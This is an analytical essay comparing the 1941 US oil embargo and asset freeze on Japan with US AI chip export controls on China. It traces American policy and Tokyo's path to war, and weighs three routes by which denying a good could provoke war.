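# The 1941 US oil embargo on Japan and the risk that denying AI chips to China provokes war

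## The question and the terms it needs

In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, and within a week it had stopped selling Japan oil. On 7 December Japan attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some commentators fear that these restrictions could also end in war. Their basic claim is that when a great power cuts a rival off from a good that the rival badly needs and cannot make for itself, the rival may go to war rather than do without.

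At the Greenwich Economic Forum in October 2023, Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, compared US chip restrictions on China to the oil embargo on Japan. He recalled that the United States had cut off Japan's oil and then its payments, and said "Chips is like oil back then" (Pringle, 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden’s chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil sanctions*). He said that neither country wanted a war, and he did not predict one. Tan (2023), in *US-China relations are 'on the brink of red lines' but war is still unlikely*, reported the same message from the talk. Dalio named an American declaration in favour of Taiwan's independence, rather than chip restrictions, as the breaking point.

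In late July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, and the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets. JACAR, Japan's official centre for Asian historical records, dates the freeze to 25 July, while American documents date it to 26 July. The dates differ because Washington announced the order on the Friday night, to take effect on the Saturday, according to a newspaper report of 28 July held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The oil embargo followed on 1 August, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor 134 days after the freeze took effect. (Pringle's article misdates the freeze to 1940, which makes the gap more than a year.) This sequence does not establish that the American measures caused the attack, since Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and its troops were moving south before the freeze began.

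### Embargoes, freezes and licences

An embargo is a government ban on selling a good, or all goods, to a named country. An asset freeze stops a country from using its funds and property held abroad, including to pay for imports, unless it has a licence.

*Executive Order 8832* (Roosevelt, 1941) froze Japanese assets by adding a single line, with the words "China, and Japan", to an existing order under which the US government had already frozen the assets of various European countries. The new line does not mention oil, but the White House (1941) explained the same day that the measure brought all financial and trade transactions involving Japanese interests under government control, with criminal penalties for violations. Officials could now stop an oil shipment by declining to release Japanese dollars, without any ban on oil. EBSCO's reference entry on the freeze places it in a series of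 American economic sanctions that began in 1938.

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. If BIS refuses every application for an item, the control amounts to an embargo on that item. BIS can also approve some sales and refuse others, and it can change its policy later. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the United States tightened its chip rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year.

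These rules restrict listed goods and technology. Unlike the 1941 order, they do not freeze the buyer's money, so a Chinese company can still pay in dollars for anything not on the list. "Chip denial" means the whole policy of keeping a rival from getting AI chips, the machines that make them, or remote access to the chips.

### AI chips and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of these calculations are simple, nearly identical and independent of one another, so the chip performs many at once, where an ordinary processor would work through them in turn. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it also saves transistors by using less precise numbers, and it reaches its memory faster. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips. By late 2025 it accounted for about half of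 the AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips in its factories, called fabs, most of which are in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that etches the finest patterns onto silicon. AI developers need chips for compute, the computing capacity available for training and running models. They train a large model on thousands of chips that work together for weeks, and they need more chips to serve its users afterwards. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown.

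A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The AI chip supply chain has several. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, though Samsung makes some other cutting-edge chips and Intel is trying to. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Much of this supply chain lies outside the United States, so Washington's power to withhold chips depends partly on other governments' cooperation.

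A company that designs its own chips no longer needs Nvidia's, but it still depends on nearly all the same other suppliers. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) makes this point about nearly every large AI company, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which is reportedly developing a chip. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told Axios that a company starting a design now would wait three years for its first chips. Chinese companies face a harder version of the problem, because the United States and several allies also control exports of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. Huawei, which lost much of its access to TSMC under US export controls, developed a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. China can therefore make some of its own AI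 chips, so its situation fits the claim in its plainest form less closely.

### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preemptive war because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The standard example is the Six-Day War, which Israel began in June 1967 by attacking Egypt's air force while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai. In a preventive war, no attack is imminent, but the attacker expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was closer to preventive than to "preemptive", the Bush administration's term for it, because the case for war rested largely on what Iraq might do with weapons of mass destruction in the years ahead.

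Preemptive wars are rare. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, cites a count by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. According to the essay, preemption is more legitimate than prevention because visible enemy preparations are better evidence of a coming attack than a guess about the distant future.

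An export control moves no troops to a border, so it gives the denied state little reason to expect an imminent attack. But it could lead that state's leaders to expect a weaker position in five years, and it could make a piece of territory more valuable to them. A war caused by chip denial would therefore most likely be a preventive war, a war of seizure, or a mixture of the two.

### Three routes from denial to war

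People who compare chips with oil often conflate three arguments for why denying a good to a state could lead to war. The state might try to seize the source of the good, fight before its own strength runs down, or strike a rival that is about to gain a lasting lead. All three can apply at once, as they arguably did in Japan in 1941, but each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

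That evidence is far better for Japan in 1941 than for China today. Historians can read records of the conferences at which Japan's leaders argued over war. Outsiders who study Beijing have only speeches, budgets, purchases and military exercises, which are a much poorer guide to motive. A confident claim about what Chinese leaders would do without chips, whether it predicts war or not, therefore deserves more suspicion than one about what Japanese leaders did without oil.

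Seizure is the simplest route. Japan wanted the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and today's counterpart would be TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Seizure makes sense only if the attacker can capture the source in working order or repair it, keep it running and bring the product home. Evidence for this route would include plans or orders that treat the fabs as an objective, and signs that an occupier could operate them. Evidence against it would be that a captured fab could not run for long without foreign machines, parts and engineers, or that China had easier ways to get chips, such as buying them under licence, smuggling them or making them at home.

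An invasion of Taiwan would not by itself show that seizure was the motive. The island has had its own government since the 1940s, and Beijing has claimed it as Chinese territory since long before AI chips existed. An analyst would also need evidence that the denial of chips changed the decision to invade, or at least its date.

A state whose strength is running down has a different reason to fight, and it may not care where the withheld good comes from. In July 1941 the Japanese navy's headquarters told the emperor that its fuel oil reserve would run out within two years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders in such a position give themselves a 50% chance of winning a war today and a 20% chance in two years. If they are sure that war is coming anyway, they do better to fight at once. If they think war is unlikely, the decline matters much less, because they will probably never have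 to fight. Decline therefore gives leaders a reason to attack only if they also expect war or find the terms of peace unbearable.

Evidence for this route would be a stock that shrinks with use, leaders who count the months it will last, and a date for war that follows from the count. Evidence against it would be strength that holds steady or grows despite the denial. Strength has to be measured relative to the rival, so a country whose compute grows by half each year still loses ground to one whose compute doubles. But losing ground in AI is different from running out of fuel. China's existing ships and missiles work without new Nvidia chips, so anyone who argues from this route has to show how a shortage of compute would lead to military weakness, and how soon. Four years of chip controls have passed without war, whereas in 1941 war came after 134 days. This is evidence against a fast version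 of the argument, but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

The third argument concerns what a rival would gain from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The first country to build AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that that country could impose its will on all rivals. If so, a country that saw itself losing the race might attack while it still could. Denying chips to China may make an American lead more likely by holding China back, and it may persuade Chinese leaders that they cannot catch up by their own efforts.

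Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers preventive attack the pathway to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. He includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes, so a preventive attack need not look like Pearl Harbor. For such an attack to happen, he argues, the race must give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must fail, meaning that they come to think force is a good idea despite the risks. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it really is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a reason to expect China's beliefs to be fairly accurate, which is that China is good at espionage and will probably be able to follow what American AI projects are doing.

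This route would be more plausible if there were signs that Chinese leaders expect AGI soon, expect the American lead to last, and think they could stop it by force. There are already reasons to doubt all three. IAPS itself notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it, in which case an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy. James Fearon, in the same volume as Mueller, argues that nuclear weapons would limit what any state could extort with AGI, and a leader who agreed with him would have less to fear from coming second. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points to several obstacles to stopping a rival by force: hundreds of targets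 on each side, unreliable intelligence about the rival's progress, and no obvious threshold at which to attack.

These judgements, including the most systematic estimate, concern a situation that no government has yet faced. For that estimate, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also judged a state more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That would reverse the 1941 comparison, because Japan attacked after losing its oil supply, whereas a state attacking to preserve its monopoly would more probably be the one that had withheld the chips.

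## From export licences to a full oil embargo, 1937 to August 1941

### Japan's dependence on American oil

In the late 1930s Japan's wells supplied about 7% of the oil it consumed. It imported nearly all the rest, mostly from the United States. From July 1937 it was fighting a war in China with trucks, aircraft and ships that needed more fuel each year.

Published figures for the American share of Japan's oil range from about 50% to 88%, mainly because they measure different things. The most common figure is 80%. Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, uses it for Japan's oil supplies in the 1930s, and Defense Media Network, in *The “Noose Around Japan’s Neck”*, uses it for oil imports. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, writes that the embargo deprived Japan of 80% of its oil requirements, which is a slightly different base because requirements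 include the oil that Japan produced at home. If 80% of imports were American, American oil made up about 74% of consumption.

The 88% figure usually refers to what Japan had lost once Britain and the Dutch joined the United States, so it covers several suppliers. The figure of about 50% is harder to explain, but it may refer to gasoline. In the spring of 1941, Charles Yost, a State Department official who worked on export licences, reviewed the trade in a memorandum titled *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*. His numbers imply that the United States supplied a little over half of Japan's gasoline imports in 1940. Warships burned fuel oil rather than gasoline, so 80% is the better guide to what an American cutoff meant for the Japanese navy.

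Japan's dependence on American oil was fairly recent. During the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902 to 1923, according to Lehmann, Britain made sure that Japan got its oil, mainly from the Dutch East Indies. Although those fields were nearly 1,500 miles closer to Japan than American ones, the United States had become Japan's largest and steadiest supplier by the late 1920s.

Japan tried several ways to protect itself against an oil cutoff. A 1934 law required oil companies in Japan to keep six months' supply in storage. In 1937 the government adopted a seven-year plan to make gasoline and heavy oil from coal, but the process needed high-pressure equipment that Japan had trouble making or importing, and output never came near the targets. Stockpiling worked better. The political scientist Bruce Russett, in an account hosted by Utrecht University, describes how Japan painfully built up reserves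 in the late 1930s, once the risk of a cutoff had become evident. But most of the oil Japan could buy was American, so the stockpile depended on American permission.

Japan was still buying ahead when Yost wrote. Since July 1940 his department had licensed about 9.2 million barrels of gasoline for Japan, more than twice Japan's normal annual imports from all countries before the war. It had also licensed some 22 million barrels of crude oil, more than the United States had shipped to Japan in any year of the war in China. About three-quarters of that crude had not yet left the United States. Yost warned that if nothing changed, Japan would be completely self-sufficient in gasoline "for an indefinite period of time".

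The other possible source was the Dutch East Indies. Germany had occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, leaving the colony's government in Batavia, now Jakarta, to deal with Japan largely alone. A Japanese delegation arrived that September to ask for more oil and other raw materials. On 7 June 1941 the Japanese consul in Batavia advised Tokyo to accept the Dutch offer. It did not meet Japan's demands for oil, rubber and bauxite (aluminium ore), but he thought Japan could not hope for better. His advice appears in *Japanese Negotiators Recommend Acceptance of Dutch Proposals* (Sheehan, 2009), apparently a repost of an American history based on intercepted Japanese cables. On 10 June the Japanese negotiators met Hubertus van Mook, the Dutch director of economic affairs, and found him more flexible than his government's written reply had been. Tokyo broke off the talks on 17 June. The Dutch had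 said they feared Japan would pass the goods on to Germany and Italy, though Russett calls this only the ostensible reason.

Japan failed to secure enough oil in Batavia to replace American supplies, but its existing trade with the Indies continued. On 10 June Hugh Dalton, Britain's minister of economic warfare, told the House of Commons that Japanese tankers were still carrying oil from the Indies to Japan, according to Hansard (1941), the record of British parliamentary debates. Yost estimated that Japan would receive about 4 million barrels of gasoline from the Indies that year under contracts already signed.

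### Restrictions that stopped short of oil

American officials had long known that cutting off Japan's oil was dangerous. In May 1939 Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, warned Roosevelt that if Japan lost American oil and could not buy enough elsewhere, it would probably send its fleet to take the Dutch East Indies. The Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) quotes the warning and notes that the administration restricted many other materials but deliberately not oil.

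| Date | Measure | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| July 1938 | The State Department asks American firms not to sell to countries that bomb civilians (a "moral embargo", with no legal force) | Aircraft and aircraft parts |
| December 1939 | Roosevelt widens the appeal | Metals for aircraft, and plans and plants for making aviation gasoline |
| 26 January 1940 | The commercial treaty of 1911 expires, six months after the United States gave notice | No goods directly |
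| 2 July 1940 | The Export Control Act becomes law, and Roosevelt issues the first list of goods that need a licence | Arms, machine tools, aluminium, magnesium and other materials |
| 26 July 1940 | Roosevelt adds to the list | High-octane aviation gasoline, aviation lubricants and the best grade of scrap iron and steel |
| 16 October 1940 | The United States stops scrap sales outside the Western Hemisphere and Britain | All iron and steel scrap |
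| December 1940 to May 1941 | Roosevelt issues a long series of further orders | Iron and steel, copper, nickel, zinc and many other goods |
| 26 July 1941 | Roosevelt freezes Japanese assets | All transactions in which Japan has an interest |
| 1 August 1941 | The State Department revokes existing oil licences | All petroleum products |

The treaty had guaranteed Japanese trade the same treatment as other countries' trade, so its end allowed Washington to single Japan out. The Export Control Act then gave the president general power to require licences for goods needed for national defence. Roosevelt announced the scrap ban in late September 1940, days after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina and a day before Japan signed a pact with Germany and Italy. Trade restrictions then came faster. The U.S. State Department's published papers include nineteen proclamations and executive orders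 from 10 December 1940 to 28 May 1941, under the heading *Economic measures by the United States affecting trade with Japan*.

The restriction on aviation gasoline was much weaker than the American public believed, because it covered only the very high grade that American military aircraft used. According to Yost, most of the gasoline licensed for Japan after the restriction began was good enough for aircraft or needed only very simple processing. Many applicants stated openly that the gasoline was for the Japanese army or navy. The rule on lubricating oil had a similar gap, and reliable reports indicated that Japan was sending some of that oil across Siberia to Germany.

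Yost proposed closing both gaps by lowering the octane limit for gasoline and tightening the definition of the lubricants, and then limiting Japan to its average purchases from 1935 to 1939. His timetable allowed for colleagues who wanted to delay most of these steps until the Japanese foreign minister had returned to Tokyo from Europe and Japan had renewed its oil contract in Batavia. They apparently wanted Japan to have Dutch oil under contract before it lost any American oil.

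The *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, written after the freeze, gives the State Department's reasons for waiting. The American public disliked sanctions and did not want to fight. Other oil-producing countries would not join an embargo unless the United States guaranteed them military help. After war began in Europe, the American army and navy advised that they were not ready to fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once, and gaining time became the main consideration. Bacon recorded that the department had expected an oil embargo to lead Japan to threaten or attack British and Dutch possessions, not to attack the United States, though the United States might then be drawn in.

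By July 1941 some of these reasons had weakened. The United States had been rearming for two years. The talks in Batavia had ended, so an American cutoff could no longer undermine the Dutch position in them. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. Bacon thought this made Japan less likely, for now, to respond to an oil embargo by promptly moving against the Indies, because a Pacific war would now expose Japan to attack from all sides.

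### How licensed sales came to nothing

On 24 July Roosevelt received the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, at the White House. Sumner Welles, acting secretary of state while Cordell Hull was away, recorded the meeting in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941). Roosevelt said he had allowed oil exports to Japan for two years because a cutoff would have given Japan a motive or a pretext to seize the Dutch East Indies. He added that if Japan attacked the Indies, the Dutch would resist, Britain would come to their aid, and because the United States was helping Britain, "an exceedingly serious situation" would follow at once.

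He also told Nomura that Americans in the eastern states, who faced a gasoline shortage, could not understand why their government let oil go to Japan. This argument was more political than practical, because Japan's oil came from California and little of it could have reached the East Coast. The State Department's general licence of 20 June for certain oil exports already excluded Atlantic ports.

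The freeze took effect two days after the meeting. That week, Time magazine compared the order to a loaded gun, pointed but not yet fired. It reported that Roosevelt had not automatically ended trade with Japan and that official loopholes still allowed it to continue.

Welles proposed rules for using it on 31 July, in a letter published as *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*. He recommended refusing Japan metals, machinery, rubber and most chemicals. He proposed a quota for oil, under which Japan could keep buying gasoline, lubricants and other petroleum products up to the amounts it bought in 1935–36, provided they were too low-grade to be used in aircraft or made into aviation fuel. Roosevelt approved the letter with the note "SW OK. FDR".

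The next day Welles cancelled the old licences. In a telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (1941), he instructed customs officers to stop oil shipments at midnight to all destinations except the Western Hemisphere, the British Empire, Egypt, the Netherlands Indies, the part of China that Japan had not occupied, and the Belgian Congo. The telegram did not mention Japan. Exporters who wanted to sell to Japan would have to apply again, under the new limits. Despite its headline, the Nelson Evening Mail's *No Oil for Japan* (1941) shows that the public announcement also described a quota. JACAR describes the measure of 1 August as a ban on oil exports to "aggressor countries", which fairly describes its effect but not its terms.

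A Japanese buyer now needed an export licence for the oil and, because of the freeze, a Treasury licence for the dollars. Even the Japanese embassy had to apply for permission to draw its running expenses. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, the U.S. State Department told Grew to explain this procedure in Tokyo.

Officials of the Foreign Funds Control, the Treasury's office for frozen assets, received applications for dollars. A committee of three set policy on them: Dean Acheson, the assistant secretary of state for economic affairs; Edward Foley of the Treasury; and Francis Shea of the Justice Department. Acheson dominated the committee. He wanted a freeze with no gaps and believed that no rational Japanese leader would attack the United States, because an attack could only end in disaster for Japan.

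The U.S. Treasury Department's *The Treasury Department to the Department of State* (1941), dated 7 August, sets out the working rules. Officials would refuse any oil application that lacked an export licence. This implied that they would approve one that had a licence, but the Treasury had not settled which funds Japan would have to use. Officials were estimating how much Japan still held in the Western Hemisphere outside the freeze, and considering whether it should have to spend that money before drawing on its frozen accounts. Applications could be left waiting until they decided.

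Officials were also holding ten applications to sell Japan cotton worth about $2 million, and fifteen for minor goods worth $167,000 in all, including fur waste and pencil slats. Other pending applications sought to use frozen accounts in the United States to pay for Latin American exports to Japan, so the freeze affected even trade that did not pass through American ports.

On 11 August, the State Department told the collector of customs at Los Angeles that it had licensed certain petroleum products for Japan, according to a note printed with the telegram to the customs officers. The licences were still subject to the Treasury's approval, and Japan never received permission to pay for the oil. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes this to Acheson, who refused to license dollar payments and overrode objections from others in the State Department.

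Japan could not easily earn new dollars either. Silk was its most important export, and the United States had been by far the largest buyer. In the letter that Roosevelt approved, Welles had recommended that the government license no imports of Japanese silk and stop buying Japanese gold. Eric Vandenbroeck, in an online account of the freeze, reports that in August the trading company Mitsui offered to barter $60 million of silk for $60 million of American goods, mainly oil, which would have required no dollars. Acheson and Vice President Henry Wallace turned the offer down on 15 September, applying the rule on silk that Roosevelt had already approved.

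Japanese diplomats kept asking about payment into the autumn. On 16 October they reported to Tokyo that the State Department wanted to postpone the question of paying for petroleum until Japan had formed a new government, according to another excerpt that Sheehan reposted. About a week later they asked Welles to release money for two tankers. According to a Japanese cable on the website ibiblio, he replied that laws protecting bank depositors prevented the government from releasing funds once they had entered an account at the Yokohama Specie Bank, Japan's foreign-exchange bank. He offered the State Department's help if Japan wished to pay by a different kind of draft. Nearly three months after the freeze, the two governments were still discussing procedure and Japan had received no oil.

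Britain froze Japanese assets at the same time as the United States, and the Dutch East Indies followed on 28 July and put trade with Japan under licence. They acted without the formal guarantee of American military help that other oil producers had earlier demanded. That day the British ambassador in Washington also suggested that British and American authorities advise fuel suppliers on South America's east coast to delay serving Japanese ships returning home around Cape Horn. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State* (1941) records the request and Welles's promise to consider it immediately.

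The three governments had not settled the details in advance. On 5 August the British member of Parliament Geoffrey Mander asked for an assurance that Japan would get no oil from British, American or Dutch territory "in practice, as well as in theory". Richard Law, a junior foreign minister, replied that the governments were still consulting, according to Hansard. Another excerpt reposted by Sheehan describes how Tokyo ordered its ships in the Indies to load the goods it had contracted for up to 1 August, and tried without much hope to restore an account through which it had paid for Dutch goods.

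Dutch participation mattered a great deal because Japan could otherwise have replaced part of its American supply with oil bought from the Dutch East Indies, as it had been trying to do in Batavia. Once the Dutch joined the embargo, Japan could get oil from the nearest large fields only by conquest or with the permission of governments that were acting together.

### Did Roosevelt intend a total embargo?

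Some historians argue that officials went further than Roosevelt had ordered. Irvine Anderson, writing in 1975, called the embargo a "bureaucratic reflex". Jonathan Utley gave more weight to Acheson, who he believed acted deliberately. Edward Miller argued in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) that the freeze on dollars was the main weapon and that Acheson made it far more severe than Roosevelt had planned. All three broadly argue that Roosevelt approved limited sales before leaving to meet Winston Churchill off Newfoundland, and that by early September, when he and Hull understood that no oil had gone to Japan, resuming sales would have looked like weakness. R. J. C. Butow similarly writes in Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, that lower-level officials soon turned the freeze into a full trade embargo.

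The State Department's papers support this view well for the first half of August. Roosevelt approved a quota, and the department issued export licences under it. Harold Ickes, his interior secretary, recorded in his diary that the president did not want to tighten the noose on Japan yet and preferred to give it an occasional jerk.

But the letter of 31 July also gave Acheson a lot of discretion. Under it, the officials who controlled the dollars would keep holding oil applications "without action" until the new export rules were in place, and would then grant licences only within those rules. Welles clearly expected some sales, but he set a maximum with no minimum and no deadline. The letter also stopped Japan from earning dollars by selling silk. Acheson defeated the purpose of the quota, but it is hard to find an instruction in the letter that he plainly disobeyed.

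The theory also explains the following months poorly. Roosevelt was back in Washington by the middle of August, and Japanese diplomats were still asking Welles about payment in October. Roosevelt might not have noticed an unauthorised embargo for a few weeks, but by October it was his policy, whoever had started it. According to The Globalist, he let Acheson's embargo stand apparently because he feared being called an appeaser.

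Lehmann, a political scientist, argues that the embargo was deliberate, not an accident, and that it grew out of American strategy after the First World War. In his account, the United States made itself Japan's oil supplier to keep Japan and Britain apart and to gain influence over both.

Part of Lehmann's evidence comes from 1918, when Japan had sent far more troops to Siberia than it had agreed to. Woodrow Wilson suspended licences for cotton exports to Japan and silk imports from it. By the end of December Japan had begun to withdraw troops, and its ambassador cited the US government's intention as one reason. When American oil shipments to Japan fell in 1920 and 1921, the Dutch worried that Japan would turn to the Dutch East Indies. Lehmann argues that the Dutch and British would not let American companies into the Indies' oilfields on a large scale until the United States had proved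 a reliable supplier to Japan. In 1928 Standard Oil received larger concessions there, and a State Department adviser assured his superiors that the Japanese navy could buy all the oil it wanted. Lehmann concludes that the United States had gained control over "the trigger for war with Japan", because everyone involved knew that a cutoff would send Japan south for Dutch oil.

This is good evidence that American officials understood early on what their oil sales meant, but weaker evidence that anyone planned the events of July 1941. Lehmann writes that the government "carefully titrated" its exports of strategic goods before the embargo. Yost's memorandum describes much looser control, with a ban on aviation gasoline that let most of it through and a department that would have to license 2 million more barrels unless someone changed the rules. Yost's colleagues wanted to wait for the Batavia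 contract, which fits Lehmann's account better because it shows officials timing restrictions with the Indies in mind. However, they were timing a quota rather than a full embargo. A long-standing interest in leverage explains why the United States could cut off Japan's oil, but not why it did so completely or why it did so in July 1941.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks that Roosevelt knew the risk and accepted it. He argues that American policy toward Japan in 1941 was a "backdoor" into the war in Europe, which Roosevelt considered far more important and which the American public did not want to enter. He defends this position against the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), a published exchange among scholars. Trachtenberg has called the charge that Roosevelt arranged the attack on Pearl Harbor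 "absurd and baseless". Reiter agrees that Roosevelt's policy toward Japan was belligerent, but says that it was also public and popular, and was meant to deter Japan.

Trachtenberg's account of what Roosevelt knew is well supported. Two days before the freeze took effect, Roosevelt himself told the Japanese ambassador how an oil cutoff could lead to a wider war. The Japanese government feared the same thing. At about that time, in a cable also on ibiblio, it told its representatives that a freeze might hasten "the development of the worst situation". It is unclear whether any American official had read the cable before Roosevelt acted.

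The evidence that Roosevelt wanted that outcome is much weaker. At the same meeting with Nomura, he offered to seek an international agreement that would make Indochina neutral, like Switzerland, if Japan withdrew its forces. He may have expected a refusal, but a president looking for war had no need to make the offer. Butow quotes Roosevelt complaining, shortly before the crisis, that he did not have "enough Navy to go round" and that every incident in the Pacific meant fewer ships in the Atlantic. A quota was also a poor way to provoke Japan. These facts suggest that, at least until August, Roosevelt was trying to frighten Japan while avoiding a Pacific war.

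Reiter's explanation also has a weakness, because a threat to cut off oil can deter only while the oil is flowing. Once the committee had stopped every sale, the United States could no longer make that threat and could only offer to resume sales in return for concessions. If the aim was deterrence, the quota Roosevelt approved would have served it better than the embargo that resulted.

Roosevelt may also have let the embargo stand because of the war between Germany and the Soviet Union. The historian Akira Iriye says in *American reaction* that from June to about September 1941 Roosevelt's main concern was to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union from the east, and that the oil embargo was part of the pressure. A fuel shortage would have made it harder for Japan to open a second war in Siberia. This explanation is plausible, and it would make the full embargo useful to Roosevelt even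 if he had not ordered it. But in Welles's record of the conversation on 24 July, Roosevelt connected oil only with the Dutch East Indies.

Most likely, Roosevelt chose the freeze because it was flexible, approved continued sales of low-grade oil, and then accepted a total embargo that Acheson's committee had created by withholding dollars. Historians have found no order from him for a complete cutoff, but he never reversed the embargo. If this account is right, he never separately decided whether a total embargo was worth the danger he had described to Nomura. Japan's leaders could not see any of this. They had read in the 1 August announcement that they could still buy some oil, and then found that no tanker could load.

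## How Tokyo decided for war, July to December 1941

No single person in Tokyo could order a war. The chiefs of the army and navy general staffs answered to the emperor, not the prime minister, and either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. Ministers and service chiefs therefore made policy at Liaison Conferences, where they bargained until they had a text they could all sign. They took the gravest decisions to an Imperial Conference, where the emperor was present but normally said nothing. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, a body of advisers to the throne, asked the questions. Nobutaka Ike translated the records of these meetings in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, one of the monographs that former Japanese officers wrote for the US Army after the war, also reproduces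 several of the decisions.

### The July decision

The German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 divided the Japanese government. The US Army historian Louis Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, describes three positions. The foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, wanted to join the attack on the Soviet Union, the army preferred to advance into Southeast Asia, and the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted better relations with the United States. The Imperial Conference of 2 July chose the southern advance but kept the talks with Washington going. Hara questioned details of the policy, according to JACAR, but the conference adopted the draft, which committed Japan to the advance even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

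Japan first occupied southern Indochina. Its leaders hoped that putting forces within reach of the Dutch East Indies would frighten the Dutch into selling the oil they had refused in Batavia. Instead, Japan lost its American oil. Tokyo had discussed a possible freeze with its own diplomats, so the embargo cannot have been the complete surprise to both the government and the high command that *Shift of Emphasis* describes, a claim that suits officers who believed Japan had been forced into war. But Japan's war plans suggest that few people expected to lose all American oil at once. The annual plans assumed that Japan would fight one country at a time, and as late as March 1941 the naval staff had only a very rough study of an all-out war against the United States and Britain.

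On 29 July Teiichi Suzuki, president of the Planning Board, which coordinated the war economy, urged the government to prepare a war for resources and to decide without hesitation. He thought the blockade would make Japan collapse within two years. According to Morton, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. Unlike Suzuki, he advised leaving the Tripartite Pact, Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy, and reaching an agreement with the United States.

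Army leaders thought the oil would be enough to fight on, and they doubted that leaving the pact would change American policy. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, agreed with Konoe that the two services had to settle their differences before anyone could decide between peace and war. By mid-August the army and navy had agreed on a strategy, but not on whether to use it.

### Why the plan included the United States

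Army and navy planners considered four ways to reach the oil of the Indies.

| Order of attack | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The Dutch East Indies, then Malaya and the Philippines | Reaches the oil first | Leaves strong British and American bases behind the advance |
| The Philippines, then Borneo, Java, Sumatra and Malaya | Advances step by step (the navy's choice) | Gives Sumatra and Malaya time to strengthen their defences |
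| Malaya, then Sumatra, Borneo, Java and the Philippines | Might delay American entry into the war (the army's choice) | Leaves American forces beside the route home |
| The Philippines and Malaya together, then the Indies from both sides | Deals with both sets of bases early | Disperses the attacking forces and is hard to coordinate |

They adopted the simultaneous attack, which according to Morton was the only plan that met both services' concerns. The case for attacking the Philippines, then an American possession, was mainly geographical, because the islands lie beside the sea route from the Indies to Japan. If Japan captured the oilfields of Borneo and Sumatra but left American aircraft and warships in the Philippines, it might have no safe way to ship the oil home. The United States was also reinforcing the islands, so an attack would become harder with every month of delay.

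This reasoning depended on the belief that the United States would fight for British and Dutch colonies. Morton thinks attacking the United States at all was perhaps Japan's major error. He cites a February 1941 Gallup poll in which 56% of Americans favoured trying to keep Japan out of the Indies and Singapore, but only 39% would risk war to do so. Roosevelt would have had to ask Congress to declare war over colonies that most voters did not want to fight for.

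The planners did have some grounds for their belief. Roosevelt had told the Japanese ambassador in July that an attack on the Indies would lead to a wider war. In the first days of December he privately promised the British ambassador armed support if Japan attacked British or Dutch territory, though he could not guarantee that Congress would approve it. If Japan had attacked only those territories, it would have been gambling that the United States would stay out. If it was wrong, it would have had to fight a better-prepared enemy already positioned beside its supply line. Naval planners understandably refused that gamble, but the alternative they chose removed any chance that the United States would stay out.

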